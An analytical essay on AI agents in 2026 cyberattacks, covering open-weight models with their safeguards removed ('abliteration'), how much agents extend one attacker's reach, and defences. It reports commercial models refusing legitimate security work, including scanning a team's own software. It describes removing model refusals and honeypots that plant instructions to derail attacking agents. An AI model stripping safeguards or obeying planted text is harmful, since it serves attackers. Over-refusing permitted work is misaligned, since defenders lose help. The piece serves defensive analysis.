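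These totals exaggerate how many models an attacker can choose from, though an attacker needs only one that works. Many of the entries are probably old, weak or copies of the same model in another format. Download counts also include repeat downloads by the same person or program. The speed at which altered models appear is better evidence of how easily attackers can get them. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, on Friday 14 August. An altered copy appeared the next day and had 4,285 downloads by Monday, according to the software vendor Engenious.

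Altered models are also available as a paid service, so users don't need powerful hardware. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that a startup called Abliteration sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, with plans starting at $20 a month. The service still blocks child sexual abuse material and content about self-harm, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). In October the company launched a cheaper version, in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) said the launch came at "the worst possible time".

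Such a service would solve the shortage of computing power that an operator like BOSSAI's faces after switching to local models. But the operator would again depend on a company that can keep payment records and close accounts. A careful criminal would have reason to avoid that, but BOSSAI's operator was not especially careful and left the server open to strangers.

### Should anyone restrict them?

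One argument for restricting open-weight models is that no one can recall them once they are published. A commercial developer that discovers misuse can improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses those options on release. It considers the resulting risk of misuse irreversible for models with dangerous hacking abilities.

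A narrower objection is that some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards and then make the altered copy convenient to use, by distributing it or selling access to it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing such models to everyone is different. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that a US company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight, 商傳媒 reported. In August, the US government introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers have new models checked before release, but it doesn't cover open-source models.

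Hugging Face already bans models designed to gain unauthorized access or produce malicious code. In early October it removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the platform still hosted another altered GLM-5.3 by the same creator, whose name didn't advertise it for that use, as well as other creators' models that were advertised for attacks. The company didn't explain why it had removed only one. If a rule depends on how creators describe their models, they can easily satisfy it by changing the description.

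Refusals also hinder security testers, who need help with attacks to do their jobs. Abliteration's sales page, *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse*, gives the example of reproducing a known flaw to check that a repair works before installing it everywhere. Abliteration has a product to sell, but defenders have run into the problem too. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the writer's team, including one to scan the team's own software. After an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI on Hugging Face, commercial models failed to help the company defend itself, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

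The Hugging Face case is a good argument for open-weight models but a weaker one for abliterated models, because it involved GLM-5.2, an ordinary release. AISI also uses models' parameters in some of its safety research, and a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to an outside company. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models.

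Some opponents of restriction also doubt that it would work. An article on the US security and law site Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their own systems instead. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that model parameters are of limited use without the computing power and tools to run them, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. BOSSAI's trouble with local models supports his point about computing power, but its operator found plenty of free tools.

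According to Blanco, Lambert has also pointed out that no one had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is weak reassurance, because the model behind an attack can be hard to identify. Acronis could tell which kind of model BOSSAI used only because the operator had exposed the server.

Removing altered models from Hugging Face would probably not have stopped BOSSAI. Akerman describes a May test in which a Financial Times journalist removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. Someone able to assemble twelve agents could presumably do the same. Removal might still deter less capable attackers, and it would do little harm to legitimate testers if they had another way to get the help they need.

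Registration could let a company check a tester's identity outside the chat, where it can catch a forged letter more easily than a model reading text can. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Independent researchers and small security teams may find it harder to qualify, and they have the strongest claim to keep using open-weight models.

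## How much do agents add to one person's reach?

How much a refusal hinders an attacker depends on how much agents add to the attacker's reach. The Kaohsiung dispatch case, in which a former ambulance driver allegedly sold incident data to four funeral businesses over about four years, is a useful comparison because it involved the same kind of data and customer. The Taipei Times reported in 2025 that prosecutors had indicted him, but Focus Taiwan's *Hacker detained for selling emergency response data to funeral firms* (2025) describes him as detained and under investigation. The Investigation Bureau's press release of 1 July 2025, the most direct source, also mentions only his detention.

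The Bureau alleges that in 2022 he got into a contractor's publicly accessible test machine and took enough reference material to intercept case data. The same method then worked across most of the country. The authorities became suspicious, published less information and tightened access, but he got around the changes. He made more than 30 million connections a year, nearly one every second. Each firm gained five to ten funerals a month, and some staff handed out business cards before the ambulance arrived.

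None of these accounts mentions AI. The press release includes pictures of programs that the Bureau says he wrote himself. He might have asked a chatbot for help with the code in later years, but the break-ins began in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year. He did have human help, since the Bureau also suspects two IT engineers who worked with the funeral firms.

The known breaches of dispatch systems in the BOSSAI case cover fewer places than his did, so agents seem to have added little to the theft of dispatch data itself.

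Agents also couldn't have made the data much cheaper. The Kaohsiung suspect charged between several thousand and tens of thousands of Taiwan dollars a month. Other funeral operators didn't need a hacker. The police officer in the Control Yuan's bribery report took NT$60,000 a month for tips, and some of the firefighters allegedly handed over their logins. A funeral firm also can't use more tips than its staff can follow up in person.

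BOSSAI's targets were much more varied than those of the Kaohsiung suspect, who found one method and repeated it on similar systems. BOSSAI's agents got data from a dispatch system, a lender and universities, each with its own software. The agents may also have shortened the preparation, which took the Kaohsiung suspect about a year, but no one has published how long BOSSAI took to build.

One person's reach includes how many organizations they can attack (breadth), how quickly each attack goes (speed), what they can do (skill), and how far into an organization they get (depth). A single number for reach would hide differences among these.

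### Breadth

An ordinary program can try one method on thousands of similar systems. An agent can also read an unfamiliar website, work out what software it runs and choose between methods, so it should help most when the targets differ. It helps less if the operator has to check much of its work.

Suppose someone wants to find weak systems among 489 candidates, the number of Thai targets in the BOSSAI case. The other figures here are assumptions:

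- A person needs one hour for a first look at each target. That makes 489 hours, or about 12 working weeks of 40 hours.
- Agents take the first look instead and flag 20% of the targets, which is about 98.
- The operator needs 30 minutes to check each flag, or about 49 hours in all.
- Three of the flags are real, so about 97% of the checking is wasted.

Despite the waste, the human work falls to a tenth. The person working alone spends 163 hours for each real flaw, and the operator with agents spends about 16. In general, the gain is the time for a first look divided by the share of targets flagged times the time to check a flag. It is sensitive to all three:

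| Change to the assumptions | Human hours without agents | Human hours with agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 489 | 49 | 10 times |
| Agents flag half of the targets | 489 | 122 | 4 times |
| Each flag takes two hours to check | 489 | 196 | 2.5 times |
| Without agents, the person uses a scanner and needs six minutes per target | 49 | 49 | None |

The last row matters most, because attackers had scanners long before they had agents. It is fairer to compare agents with a person using good conventional tools, and the gain would then depend on how many of the targets those tools can't handle. A vendor who compares agents with a person working entirely by hand will find a large gain, but few attackers ever worked that way.

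False findings also slow an attacker down less than one might expect from the 97% figure. An attacker who needs only one victim can stop at the first real flaw, and checking the flags in random order would turn one up after about 25 checks on average, or about 12 hours. Missed flaws matter less too, because an attacker who doesn't care which organization gets hit can miss half of them and use the rest, whereas a penetration tester who misses half of a client's flaws has done a bad job.

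The South Korean hacker's jump in pace, though not a controlled comparison, is in line with the first row.

### Speed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in July that parts of an attack that once took weeks, such as finding vulnerabilities and studying targets, can now take minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Making one part much faster can still save only a modest share of the total time. If an intrusion takes 100 hours and finding a weakness takes 40 of them, an agent that finds it in minutes still leaves 60 hours of work, so the whole attack is only about 1.7 times as fast.

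The pasting between BOSSAI's agents was a delay of this kind.

Agents gain more from working without breaks. CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers* quotes Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, who attributes the results of the July attack on Taiwan's government to an agent that "never stops working". The attack's four days contained 96 hours, of which a person working eight-hour days would work 32, so an agent no faster or cleverer than that person could still do three times as much. If all eight of the attack's agents had run the whole time, they would have worked 768 hours, or about 19 forty-hour weeks for one person. They probably didn't all run throughout, and some of those hours went into dead ends.

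Speed matters more for some weaknesses than others. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers race to reach people who haven't installed it, and a few days can decide who gets hit. Speed matters less for a database of patient records that has been open for years, since a slower attacker could have got in too. For systems like that, the more important change is that someone is more likely to look. The NCSC warns that an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, and BOSSAI's agents found several systems that took no great skill to enter once someone tried.

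### Skill

Like Acronis, the NCSC sees AI as adding reach more than sophistication, but its position is less clear. The agency said in its November statement that the tools these agents use "provide no new capability" that a typical attacker couldn't get elsewhere. It also said that the systems contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if attackers could already download the tools but didn't know how to use them. In that case, an agent that reads a tool's manual and interprets its errors gives a weak attacker the abilities of an average one but gives an expert nothing new.

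Research on beginners doesn't settle how large that help is. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) tested whether one inexperienced person using an open-source agent framework could match the 29 entrants in the previous year's hacking competition on a rebuilt version of its challenges. The study ran for almost a year. With only one subject, no one can separate the framework's help from the person's talent or the year of practice. Competition challenges also have solutions, and a beginner who knows that will keep trying longer than one facing a system that may have no flaw.

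*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a study of cybercrime forums published in March 2026, found that coding with AI looked much like what forum users had done before, which is evidence against the idea that AI is turning everyone into a hacker. Criminals mostly reused other people's code with little change, and the users who were keen to learn mostly worked on legitimate software. When people praised AI for coding, they were usually talking about their day jobs or hobbies. Some used language models to pad out forum posts, hoping to improve their reputations, and others worried that AI would take their programming jobs.

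If beginners could already attack websites with copied code, a model that writes the code replaces one source of outside help with another. But the study is limited evidence about late 2026, because it came out half a year before the rise in agent attacks that the NCSC reports, and people who discuss hacking on forums may differ from those who hack without discussing it there. BOSSAI's operator could assemble twelve agents from several harnesses, which takes more skill than copying a script.

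### Depth

Evidence from the campaigns suggests that agents have so far mainly helped attackers reach more systems, rather than get deeper into each one. BOSSAI's agents mostly took whatever was available on the first system they entered. The agents in the July attack on Taiwan went further. CPO Magazine reports that they installed lasting hidden access on government web applications, and that at least one found a flaw in the way a government identity service checks signatures. However, that attack was not necessarily one person's work.

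An experiment from November points to the same limit. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), researchers had Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, attack a network by itself with the same budget as the study's human testers. The agent failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside the network. The researchers concluded that deeper penetration remained difficult without a human, at least in the setting they tested.

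Stronger models may already have made that conclusion outdated. On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The institute hadn't planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC tells organizations to reassess their risk. A simulated network differs from a company with staff watching the alarms, and an attacker who depends on local models, like BOSSAI's operator, can't use the best ones. But open-weight models trail the best models by months, so this result is a reason to expect deeper attacks by individuals in 2027.

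Given what Claude found at the Mexican water utility, Ford's view that an agent can't tell which systems matter is too strong as a general rule. A better reason to expect shallow attacks is that current agent attacks generate so much activity that the NCSC considers them easy to detect. An attacker who copies an open database in ten minutes may not care about an alarm, but one who needs a week to spread through a network has to avoid being thrown out. Easy detection therefore limits how far attackers get into each network far more than how many networks they can reach, though the NCSC warns that future systems may be built to be stealthier.

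### A new threat or a faster old one?

The argument that agents change the threat rests mostly on cost. Suppose one target in 200 yields data worth $1,000. The average target is then worth $5, too little for anyone to spend an hour on it. If an agent can examine each target for a dollar, attacking all 200 becomes profitable. Small clinics, schools and clubs that were once not worth attacking would become worthwhile targets. The attacker could also afford to return every week to see whether someone has made a mistake.

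Matt Hartman of the Merlin Group makes a version of this argument in CPO Magazine, saying of the July attack that "the important detail isn't the autonomy, it's the economics". Dream's researchers likewise believe that the cost of a competent attack has collapsed while the cost of defense has not. Neither gives a figure. The NCSC is more specific, attributing the lower costs largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

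On the other hand, attackers could have used almost every technique in these campaigns in 2020. Diana Kelley of Noma Security says in the same article that the agents relied on exposed APIs, weak passwords and other known problems. She adds that even the previously unknown flaws in public examples of AI discoveries belong to known classes. The Kaohsiung case supports her, since one man using ordinary programs allegedly achieved both volume and persistence, keeping up millions of connections for years and adapting when the authorities responded.

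The NCSC's statement of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), offers evidence for both arguments. The agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organizations in several sectors have reported incidents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies see a rise too. Artex, the framework the South Korean hacker used, is getting the most attention. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Artex was also reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

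It is unclear how the November statement fits with what British officials were saying shortly before. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates but that no one had seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the flood of newly discovered flaws as of 3 November. The later statement may draw on newer reports. It may also measure something else, because the number of attacks that use AI can rise sharply while the total stays flat if existing attackers are changing tools. The NCSC hasn't published counts that would show which happened.

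Companies in Japan reported 303 cases of unauthorized access to personal data in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 to 52, compared with between three and four in the previous fiscal year. These figures don't show that agents caused the increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers using AI, without giving a share.

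The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on a single Japanese service on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If all of them filed reports, that attack alone would produce more than the 2,094 reports that Japan's regulator received between April and mid-October. The same article describes a private survey that found 237 breach cases in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. Before the autumn, such providers had accounted for fewer than ten cases a month. Attackers may therefore have found better targets as well as better tools. Publicity could also have inflated the October figures, since companies report a breach when they discover it, and news of other breaches prompts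 them to check for their own.

The two arguments differ less over the facts than over whether quantity matters. It matters a great deal to an organization with an open database, which was safe only as long as no one looked. An organization without such weaknesses has less reason to think its position had changed by November, though the result of 1 December weakens that reassurance. On the present evidence, agents have mainly increased breadth and persistence. They have also sped up some steps, helped weaker attackers by an unknown amount, and added depth in only a few cases.

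### Which attackers become known

Much of the detailed evidence exists because attackers were careless, as in the BOSSAI, firewall, knaithe and Mexican cases. Attackers who secured their servers are missing from this collection.

This bias could make agents look either less or more useful than they are. People who leave their servers open probably make other mistakes, such as accepting false findings, so careful attackers may get much more out of the same agents. But people who tried agents, achieved nothing and gave up are also missing. An attacker who hits hundreds of organizations is more likely to be noticed than one who hits five, so the typical user of agents looks more ambitious than he is. Police cases start from victims and sales, so they overrepresent attackers who succeeded.

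Security companies supply most of the analysis, and they gain from alarming findings. Hartman advises fighting automation with automation. Ford recommends combining machine speed with human expertise, and Bugcrowd sells access to human security researchers. Both may be right, but their statements about collapsing costs shouldn't be treated as measurements. Acronis also sells security software, but part of its report describes the agents' failures, and those findings are more credible because they make the threat look smaller. The evidence about the July attack is thinner. Tenable notes that Dream is the only company to have published a technical analysis of the archive, and considers a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic hacker the likeliest culprit, only slightly ahead of the state itself.

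None of the campaigns has a control group, so measuring what agents added to BOSSAI would require knowing what the same operator would have achieved in the same months with ordinary scanners. The closest substitute is the South Korean hacker's record before he adopted agents, but he also had a year more experience by the time he began using them.

Experiments can provide the missing comparison between attackers with and without agents. *Beyond Automation* paired 40 people, mainly by their penetration testing experience, and gave an AI agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Because the groups were matched this way and attacked the same environment, better hackers or easier targets would be unlikely to explain a difference in their results. Any difference would apply only to the tasks tested, though. The participants had permission to attack a fixed network, whereas a criminal has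 to choose victims, stay hidden and find a buyer for the data.

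## What should defenders do?

Each weakness that BOSSAI's agents exploited has a well-known fix, and most of the fixes are cheap. Getting thousands of small organizations to apply them is harder, and many of those organizations don't know they are vulnerable.

### Four weaknesses and their remedies

| Weakness | Where the agents found it | Main control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data served without a login | Taipei fire department's patient platform | Have the server check the user's login and permissions on every request | The platform's owner or builder |
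| Default password | Dispatch-technology vendor's database | Force a new password at installation and keep the administration page off the internet | The vendor |
| Secret in public web code | Emergency management information system | Keep the key on the server and replace the old one | The site's developers |
| SQL injection | Taiwanese lender and Thai universities, three of which lost data | Send commands and visitors' input to the database separately | The sites' developers |

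A login page alone might not have protected the patient platform. Some sites ask for a password but still return records to anyone who requests them directly, so the server has to check every request, including whether the user is allowed to see that patient's records. An owner can test for records exposed without a login by requesting each page and API while logged out. The data also dated from 2018. A fire department may have to keep medical records for years, but it can keep them on a server that isn't reachable from the public internet.

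At the dispatch vendor, the default credentials gave access to the database's most powerful account through its administration page, according to The Hacker News. Changing the password or taking the page off the internet would have blocked that route. Doing both is safer, since an installer may forget one.

If a site's public code contains a key, every visitor's browser has already downloaded it. Deleting the key from the next version doesn't help against someone who saved an earlier version, so the developers also have to issue a new key. Tools that search code for keys before publication can catch most of these mistakes. Exposed developer documentation is a less serious problem. In the July attack on Taiwan's government, agents followed an address in a portal's public code to the manual for the national login system and downloaded sample programs, but Tenable reports that this led to no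 confirmed break-in.

Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. The site sends the database a fixed command and passes the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input as a value and never as an instruction. The lender's developers should check all their code for commands that have input inserted directly into them, instead of repairing only the 16 vulnerable points that the agents found.

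Software updates would probably have fixed few of these weaknesses, because the owners had created most of them when setting up or writing their own systems. Tenable similarly found that no single catalogued software flaw was decisive in the July attack. An organization could fix every catalogued flaw and still have an open database.

### Why being small no longer protects anyone

Many organizations with such weaknesses have escaped attack because no attacker examined them. Suppose that attackers working by hand examine 50 out of 10,000 small organizations each year, chosen at random. An organization that leaves a database open for eight years has a 96% chance of not being examined in that time. If agents let the attackers examine 5,000 a year, that chance falls to 0.4%, even though the database is no easier to open.

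The figures are invented. Ordinary scanners had already removed this protection from popular software with known flaws. Agents remove it from one-off websites too, so a clinic can no longer count on attackers spending their time on a bank instead.

Being harder to attack than others still helps. The attacker in the firewall campaign usually gave up on organizations that had made basic fixes, which is some of the best evidence that the standard advice works.

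### What the official guidance asks for

The most direct US guidance is *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 30 November 2026. CISA uses "agentic offensive frameworks" to mean platforms, such as Artex, that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. It says these platforms change the speed and scale of attacks but not their methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

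It therefore asks for familiar measures:

- Reduce exposure by taking systems off the internet where possible, installing updates, requiring a second proof of identity that resists phishing, limiting what each account can do, and dividing networks so that one break-in doesn't open everything.
- Improve detection by storing logs on a separate, protected system and watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
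- Prepare a response by rehearsing likely incidents, naming people who may carry out pre-approved steps, and practising how to preserve evidence.

Taking systems off the internet is the defense that best fits the BOSSAI case. Two-factor authentication doesn't protect a page that has no login. CISA's alert lists the abuse of API permissions and leaked credentials among the incidents to rehearse, but doesn't recommend that organizations search their own websites for the flaws that cause these incidents.

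CISA bases the alert on "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert gives no figures for how many of the incidents each measure would have prevented. None of its advice depends on the agents being especially clever, although it describes them as "super intelligence".

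The FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift on the same day. It runs until 1 March 2027 through all 55 of the bureau's field offices and is open to anyone from a large bank to a county government, according to *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026). Its six aims are to defend at machine speed, secure the passwords and keys built into software, check trusted software for malicious updates, put controls on one's own AI systems, verify people who ask for access, and keep operating during an attack.

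Caputo describes the first aim as using AI to stop automated break-ins. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) gives a fuller description, which is mostly about people. Organizations should decide in advance which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a step that might interrupt an essential service. They should also know what each built-in key can reach and how to shut it off. That advice would have applied to the key in the Taiwanese emergency management site.

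The FBI's main evidence is that some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, points out that the FBI's announcement didn't include how often this happened. Three hours is a sensible time to plan for, but it may be far from typical.

Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security had given much the same advice in May. dig.watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* lists vulnerability management, limited permissions, multi-factor authentication, offline backups, and closing unneeded external services and test interfaces. The last measure is directly relevant to the Kaohsiung dispatch case, in which the hacker allegedly started from a contractor's publicly accessible test machine.

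The Taiwanese agency supported its warning with assessments of how well new models find and exploit flaws, but these don't show which defenses work. The agency also urged organizations to focus more on recovery and damage control. That is good advice against ransomware, but it does less against BOSSAI because backups can't undo the copying of patient records. The July attack came two months after this guidance and still succeeded partly because of predictable passwords.

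Taoyuan's fire department acted after a breach, so its measures are more specific. Besides the tighter connections, log checks and penetration tests, it promised to install software that detects suspicious behavior on its computers and to block malicious internet addresses, 張 reported. Tightening the connections is probably the most useful measure if the intruders got in through them. Blocking addresses is the weakest because BOSSAI's operator had a fleet of rented servers and could have switched to another. The department hasn't published what was wrong with the connections or any test of the repair.

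### Do the agents' habits help defenders?

Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed. Tenable suggests watching for rapid requests to successive parts of an API, mass password testing, and scans of several connected systems within minutes of a first break-in. It warns that lists of known malicious addresses aren't enough, because agents' traffic closely resembles legitimate security testing. Organizations can more easily tell the two apart if their own testers announce beforehand when they will test and from which addresses.

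Defenders can use noise to detect an agent mostly while it is still searching. Once it has found a database without a login, its requests succeed and may look like those of a busy employee. Limiting how much each visitor can download helps even if nobody is watching. With a limit of 100 records an hour, copying 10,000 records takes about four days instead of a few minutes, unless the attacker spreads the work over many addresses.

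An alarm also needs someone to respond to it. If a small utility's only technician works eight hours a day, five days a week, a three-hour intrusion that starts at a random time has about a two-thirds chance of ending before the technician is next at work. The noise can also do harm. The NCSC found that some recent agent attacks had caused downtime, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). Downtime could be worse than a leak for an emergency dispatch system.

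Repeated failures also help defenders, because each leaves a log entry and a site can lock an account after several wrong passwords. But they may not give defenders much time. In an attack that the security company Sysdig documented, an agent failed to add a login of its own, worked out why and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. Tenable concludes from this that the time defenders have to respond has shrunk to "near zero". However, the 31 seconds covers one correction rather than a whole intrusion, and even the quick cases the FBI describes seem to have taken hours.

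Because agents tend to believe false results, defenders can mislead them with decoys, which also catch human attackers. The usual decoy is a honeypot, a system with no legitimate users, so any visit to it is suspicious. A fake password in a file works the same way, because only an intruder would try it.

Researchers have adapted honeypots to detect AI agents. In an experiment published in 2024 and updated in 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research put decoy servers on the internet with planted text that a language model would probably obey but a human or an ordinary program would not. It also timed the replies, since a model usually answers faster than a person. Out of more than eight million attack attempts over about three months, the researchers found eight that might have come from AI agents. The method misses agents that ignore the planted text, and the trial ran long before the rise in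 agent attacks in autumn 2026, so its results are weak evidence of how common such attacks are now.

A 2024 system called Mantis, from researchers at George Mason University, went further and was designed to stop the agents. It led them to decoy services and returned text meant to derail the attack, which worked over 95% of the time in the researchers' tests. Those tests used the models of that time, and developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions. A harness can also filter out such instructions. One version of Mantis was designed to take over the attacker's machine, which may be illegal and could affect a third party whose computer the attacker had hijacked.

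Simple decoys are still worthwhile for an organization that can respond when one raises an alarm. False findings would also have given BOSSAI's overloaded operator more to read. But the system in the July attack discarded several false findings on its own, so defenders shouldn't count on decoys continuing to fool agents. Defenders who set up a decoy also still need to fix the real database next to it.

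### Old advice and small organizations

Organizations have heard this guidance before. In January 2026, the FBI launched a ten-week campaign with ten recommendations, beginning with phishing-resistant logins and a risk-based plan for managing vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Winter SHIELD*. Countershift builds on that campaign. If the advice needed repeating ten months later, ignorance probably wasn't the main obstacle to following it.

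Money is one obstacle. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with longstanding weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment. The amount of work is another obstacle. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* had already warned that organizations would face a large number of updates for flaws built up over decades. Industry trackers counted about 17,000 new software vulnerabilities in October 2026, up from 4,000 a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *AI自主攻擊入侵美聯邦機構 CISA發布指引急防「機器速度」威脅* (2026).

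No organization uses all the affected software. If 1% of those flaws affect a given town's systems, and each takes an hour to assess and repair, the monthly work rises from 40 hours to 170. That is an increase from one week of a technician's time to the whole month, so telling the technician to work faster won't help much.

It makes more sense to start with work that doesn't need repeating every month. A town can take a database off the internet, change its default passwords, close old test sites and delete records it no longer needs. These jobs take some effort once and an occasional check afterward, and they address much of what went wrong in the BOSSAI case. Updates also become less urgent for a system that is no longer on the internet.

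Monitoring never ends, so small organizations need to share it. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes about five full-time staff once holidays are included. No rural hospital will hire five people for that, but if 20 hospitals shared the team, each would pay a quarter of one salary.

Several security executives quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) want the US government to help pay for these defenses. Harry Thomas of Frenos thinks the guidance came late, and asks for shared monitoring and regional responders who understand industrial equipment. He gives the example of a worker at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what can be disconnected without cutting off the water. A shared team could send the alert but wouldn't know how the utility's pipes are laid out, so the utility has to work out the answer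 in advance. This makes the FBI's advice about deciding who may act more useful than it first sounds.

Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens adds that small teams need detection rules that work in the tools they already have. These executives' companies sell security products and could gain from such spending, but the staffing numbers support their argument. Taiwan's May guidance also promised small and medium-sized firms more support through TWCERT/CC, a national center that helps companies with security incidents.

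Defenders can also share warnings. If the FBI has already seen an attack at three companies, Thomas wants the fourth to hear about it. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compares the government's role to a weather station. He says some organizations may dislike being warned because they may later have to explain what they did about it. That discomfort is useful, at least where the organization could have acted.

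Governments could also run the simpler searches themselves and tell owners what they find. Checking whether a page opens without a login is quick, and an agency that checked every fire department in its country might have found the Taipei platform before the attacker did. Testing for SQL injection is more intrusive and would need the owner's permission or a clear legal basis.

AI may help with some of the work, but Roy Katmor of Orchid Security and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security disagree about how much. Katmor wants public funding for automated defense, since organizations can't solve the problem by hiring. Guccione warns against putting AI tools on top of a "broken foundation". NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* takes a position between them, that defenders can do a lot with AI but can't use it in the same way as attackers. One reason is that a defender's mistakes can do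 more harm. An attacking agent that misjudges a target wastes a few minutes, while a defending agent that wrongly disconnects a dispatch system could delay an ambulance. Automatic responses should therefore start with steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending a single account.

### What suppliers and model developers could do

A city fire department can't rewrite software it bought. If a supplier sells ten departments a product with a default password, each department depends on its installers remembering to change it. The supplier can fix the problem for all ten by designing the product so that it won't start until someone changes the password.

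The UK has banned universal default passwords in consumer devices since 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted that year, will require secure default settings in a much wider range of products from December 2027. Neither law would have covered a dispatch database in Taiwan. Without waiting for a law, a public body can put the same duties in its contracts: no default passwords, an independent test before it accepts the system, and prompt notice of any breach. Small towns have little bargaining power alone, so a national fire agency could write one contract for all of them.

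Suppliers of penetration-testing platforms are harder to regulate, because anyone can delete a permission check from open-source code and legitimate testers rely on the same tools. Acronis raises the question of how people will use open-source platforms in future.

Developers of commercial models can see some attacks before the victims do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, closed the accounts, and notified affected organizations and the authorities. The company described more groups of attackers in a September 2026 report, which Acronis cites.

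Refused requests can also help defenders. A refusal stops that model from helping, but it doesn't alert the organization named in the request. The developer could warn that organization or the national response team. It would need a high threshold for doing so, because too many weak warnings would overwhelm the small teams they were meant to help. A reasonable starting threshold would be several refused requests from one account that name real organizations in different countries.

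AI developers can't see what an attacker does after switching to local models, as BOSSAI's operator did. The companies that rented him servers were then better placed to notice the attacks, because scans of hundreds of organizations pass through their networks. Like developers, these companies can't always tell an attack from an authorized test, but they can ask the customer for proof of authorization and suspend the server if none arrives.
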